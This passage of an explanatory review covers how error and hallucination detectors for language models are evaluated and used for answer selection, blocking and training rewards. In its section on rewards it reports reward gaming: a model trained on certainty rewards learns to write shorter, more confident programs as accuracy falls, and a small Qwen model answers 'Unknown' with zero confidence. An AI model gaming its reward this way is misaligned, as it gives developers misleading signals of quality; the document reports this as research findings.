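Comparing against 256 samples per question makes the saving look more impressive than it is, because the accuracy of majority voting often changes little beyond a few dozen samples. A fixed budget of about 45 samples would use the same amount of compute as the new method.

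### Choosing or blocking one answer

A system can choose the wrong answer even when the candidate answers are ranked perfectly. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five answers, four of which share the same error. If the right answer scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1, the within-question AUROC is 1. A vote weighted by the scores would still pick the wrong answer, by 4 to 2, but taking the highest-scoring answer would work.

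In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B wrote 256 attempts to correct or retract each claim that a detector had flagged. When probes chose the attempt, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when the choice was based on Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. A difficulty score couldn't have helped choose among the attempts, since they all concerned the same claim. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged the results and labeled the probes' training data, so the probes may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

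An operator who blocks answers one at a time also needs to know how many errors will get through. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with 2,326 answers to competition maths problems, of which 99 were wrong. Their most effective check solves the problem again and compares the results. One new solution agreed with 80.2% of the right answers and 9.0% of the wrong ones. The system keeps generating new solutions until enough agree with the answer to release it or enough disagree to withhold it.

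The researchers chose the stopping rule on one part of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 15 splits. The system released 76.1% of answers on average, and in every split fewer than 1.5% of the released answers were wrong. P(True) and the average token probability both ranked answers better than chance, but no cutoff on either score passed the researchers' test, even for a 2% error target.

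A guarantee like this requires many marked answers. Lee and colleagues compared 23 rules, so each had to meet a stricter standard of evidence. Even a rule that made no errors would have to release 406 marked answers to show that its error rate was below 1.5%. The calculation also treats answers as independent, although errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. Solving a problem again takes a lot of compute, about 5,400 tokens each time, and doesn't catch self-consistent errors.

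When a system blocks part of a long reply, the detector's delay also matters. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured how far a model gets into a false passage before an alarm. The study's detector raised an alarm 11–13 tokens into the false passages it caught, compared with 31 tokens for a linear score on each token at the same false alarm rate. Even with the faster detector, a reader watching the text appear may see the false claim before the alarm.

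Checking repeatedly also creates more chances for a false alarm. With 31 independent checks and a 1% false alarm rate at each, 27% of correct answers would trigger at least one alarm. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) measures false alarms over the whole answer. When it allowed up to 30% of correct answers to trigger an alarm, its detector caught 66%, 69% and 88% of hallucinations on three question sets. On the 800 easy questions above, a 30% false alarm rate could block 228 correct answers.

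### Using scores as training rewards

In a common training method called GRPO, a model writes several responses to one prompt, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard formula. If response i has reward R_i, its weight in training is

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε),

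where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If the reward depends only on the prompt, every R_i equals R̄ and every A_i is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Adding a score that depends only on the prompt to a reward for correctness also has no effect, because it changes R_i and R̄ by the same amount.

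A score that is almost constant can be worse than a constant one. Suppose half the responses to a prompt have a reward of 0.500 and half have 0.501, only because of rounding. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into weights of about −1 and +1, as large as if half the responses were right and half wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) avoids this problem by using a version that subtracts the averages without dividing.

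Question-level scores do work as rewards when the responses are themselves questions. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026), one model writes practice tasks for another, and a probe predicts whether the second model will solve a task only some of the time. Different tasks get different scores, so the scores can be used to reward some tasks more than others. For code puzzles, the share that a 3-billion-parameter model solved in one to three of eight attempts rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. Before training, Wolf and colleagues also check how much a probe's scores vary, because even an accurate probe is almost useless for training if it gives every new task nearly the same reward.

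When the responses are answers, differences in score also have to correspond to differences in correctness. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it for certainty instead of for passing tests. With a reward based on token entropy, accuracy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, while training on real test results reached 15.4% after 100 steps.

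After the early gain, accuracy plateaued or declined with all four certainty rewards, falling to 9.3% by step 200 with self-certainty. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Shorter responses scored as more certain, so the model learned to write less, and certainty rose for both correct and incorrect programs.

Probe scores have worked better as rewards for specific corrections. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma to correct or retract flagged claims, with probes scoring each attempt. The complete system, which picks the best of 32 attempts, reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, while 13 came from successful corrections and 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the reply. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained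 model reduced false claims by roughly 31%, so training accounts for less than half of the full reduction.

GRPO can also teach a model to state its error rate on a question, as long as its responses state different confidences. As before, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. One reward in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* is

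R = Y − (c − Y)².

If a model answers a question correctly a fraction r of the time, the average penalty is smallest when its confidence c equals r, so training over many samples favours responses with confidence near r.

Without the Y at the front, only the penalty would remain, and a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. With Y included, this earns 0, while an honest attempt with c = r earns r² on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of gaming under some rewards, when a small Qwen model began answering "Unknown" with confidence 0.

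### What to report, and how detectors do in use

A detector's pooled AUROC can change when users ask a different mix of questions, even if the detector and the model stay the same. In the 1,000-question example, the difficulty score has an AUROC of 0.875 with 200 hard questions. It would be 0.72 with 50 hard questions, 0.57 with 10, and 0.5 with none.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common errors are. The detector that catches 60% of errors and falsely flags 10% of right answers is right in 86% of its alarms when half the answers are wrong, but in only 24% when one in twenty is wrong. *Grounding Probes* reports a similar drop in real data. The probe's F1, which combines the share of correct alarms with the share of errors caught, was 0.763 overall but about 0.40 on replies from the two models that hallucinated least. Its AUROC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and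 0.859 when averaged across tasks.

Developers should report the mix of questions, the error rate, and the hits and false alarms at the threshold they intend to use. Campos and colleagues recommend giving a within-problem score alongside the pooled score. A baseline that uses only the question, tested on the same data, would show how much the answer adds to the prediction. *The Detectability Gap* notes that the compute needed to run a detector also matters, since a classifier that uses little compute itself may depend on several extra generations.

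Campos and colleagues trained detectors to predict whether a program was correct, and others to predict whether a model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. For Qwen, the verdict detectors had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74 on competition problems but 0.45 to 0.49 on a new kind of task, practical tasks that require calling software libraries. The model's probability for its verdict, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.55 on the practical tasks. Detectors of program correctness transferred better, largely because they identified problems that the model tends to fail.

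Developers already run probes in live systems. Campos and colleagues cite work on Google's Gemini in which probes serve as a first check that takes little compute, but those probes detect misuse, not wrong answers. This work shows that reading hidden states at scale is practical, but it gives little evidence of how well error detectors would perform in live systems.

The monitor built by Prasad and colleagues gives a better idea of what changes when a detector is put into use. In validation, the probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94. When the full system ran on new replies, 85% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 56% of false claims. The full system first needed another probe to find the claims, and its detector read the hidden states of the newly trained model instead of the original. Its results are not directly comparable with the validation AUROC, because a detector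 with a high AUROC can still miss many errors at a strict threshold.

### When a warning about the question is enough

In the 1,000-question example, a warning on the hard questions covers 80% of the errors, but also 40 right answers. Someone looking up facts may find 95% accuracy on the remaining questions good enough. For code, Campos and colleagues conclude that detectors are better suited to deciding which problems need testing than to choosing among programs written for the same problem.

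Resampling can remove many of the errors that a question-level score misses. If a model has 95% accuracy on each easy question, at least two of three independent answers will be right 99.3% of the time. Majority voting would leave about 6 errors on the 800 questions and block no right answers, whereas the within-question detector left 16 errors and blocked 76 right answers. Voting requires the model to generate three times as many answers.

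Voting removes errors only if they are occasional wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right. If the model always gets 760 of the easy questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong, voting removes none of the errors. But those 40 questions then have a higher error rate than the rest, so a more precise question-level score could find them.

Warnings about the question are least adequate for agents that take many actions. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, even though no single step looks risky. Voting is also harder when there are many acceptable ways to edit a file or word an email. A reviewer who can check only two of the 20 steps needs a detector that identifies which actions went wrong.
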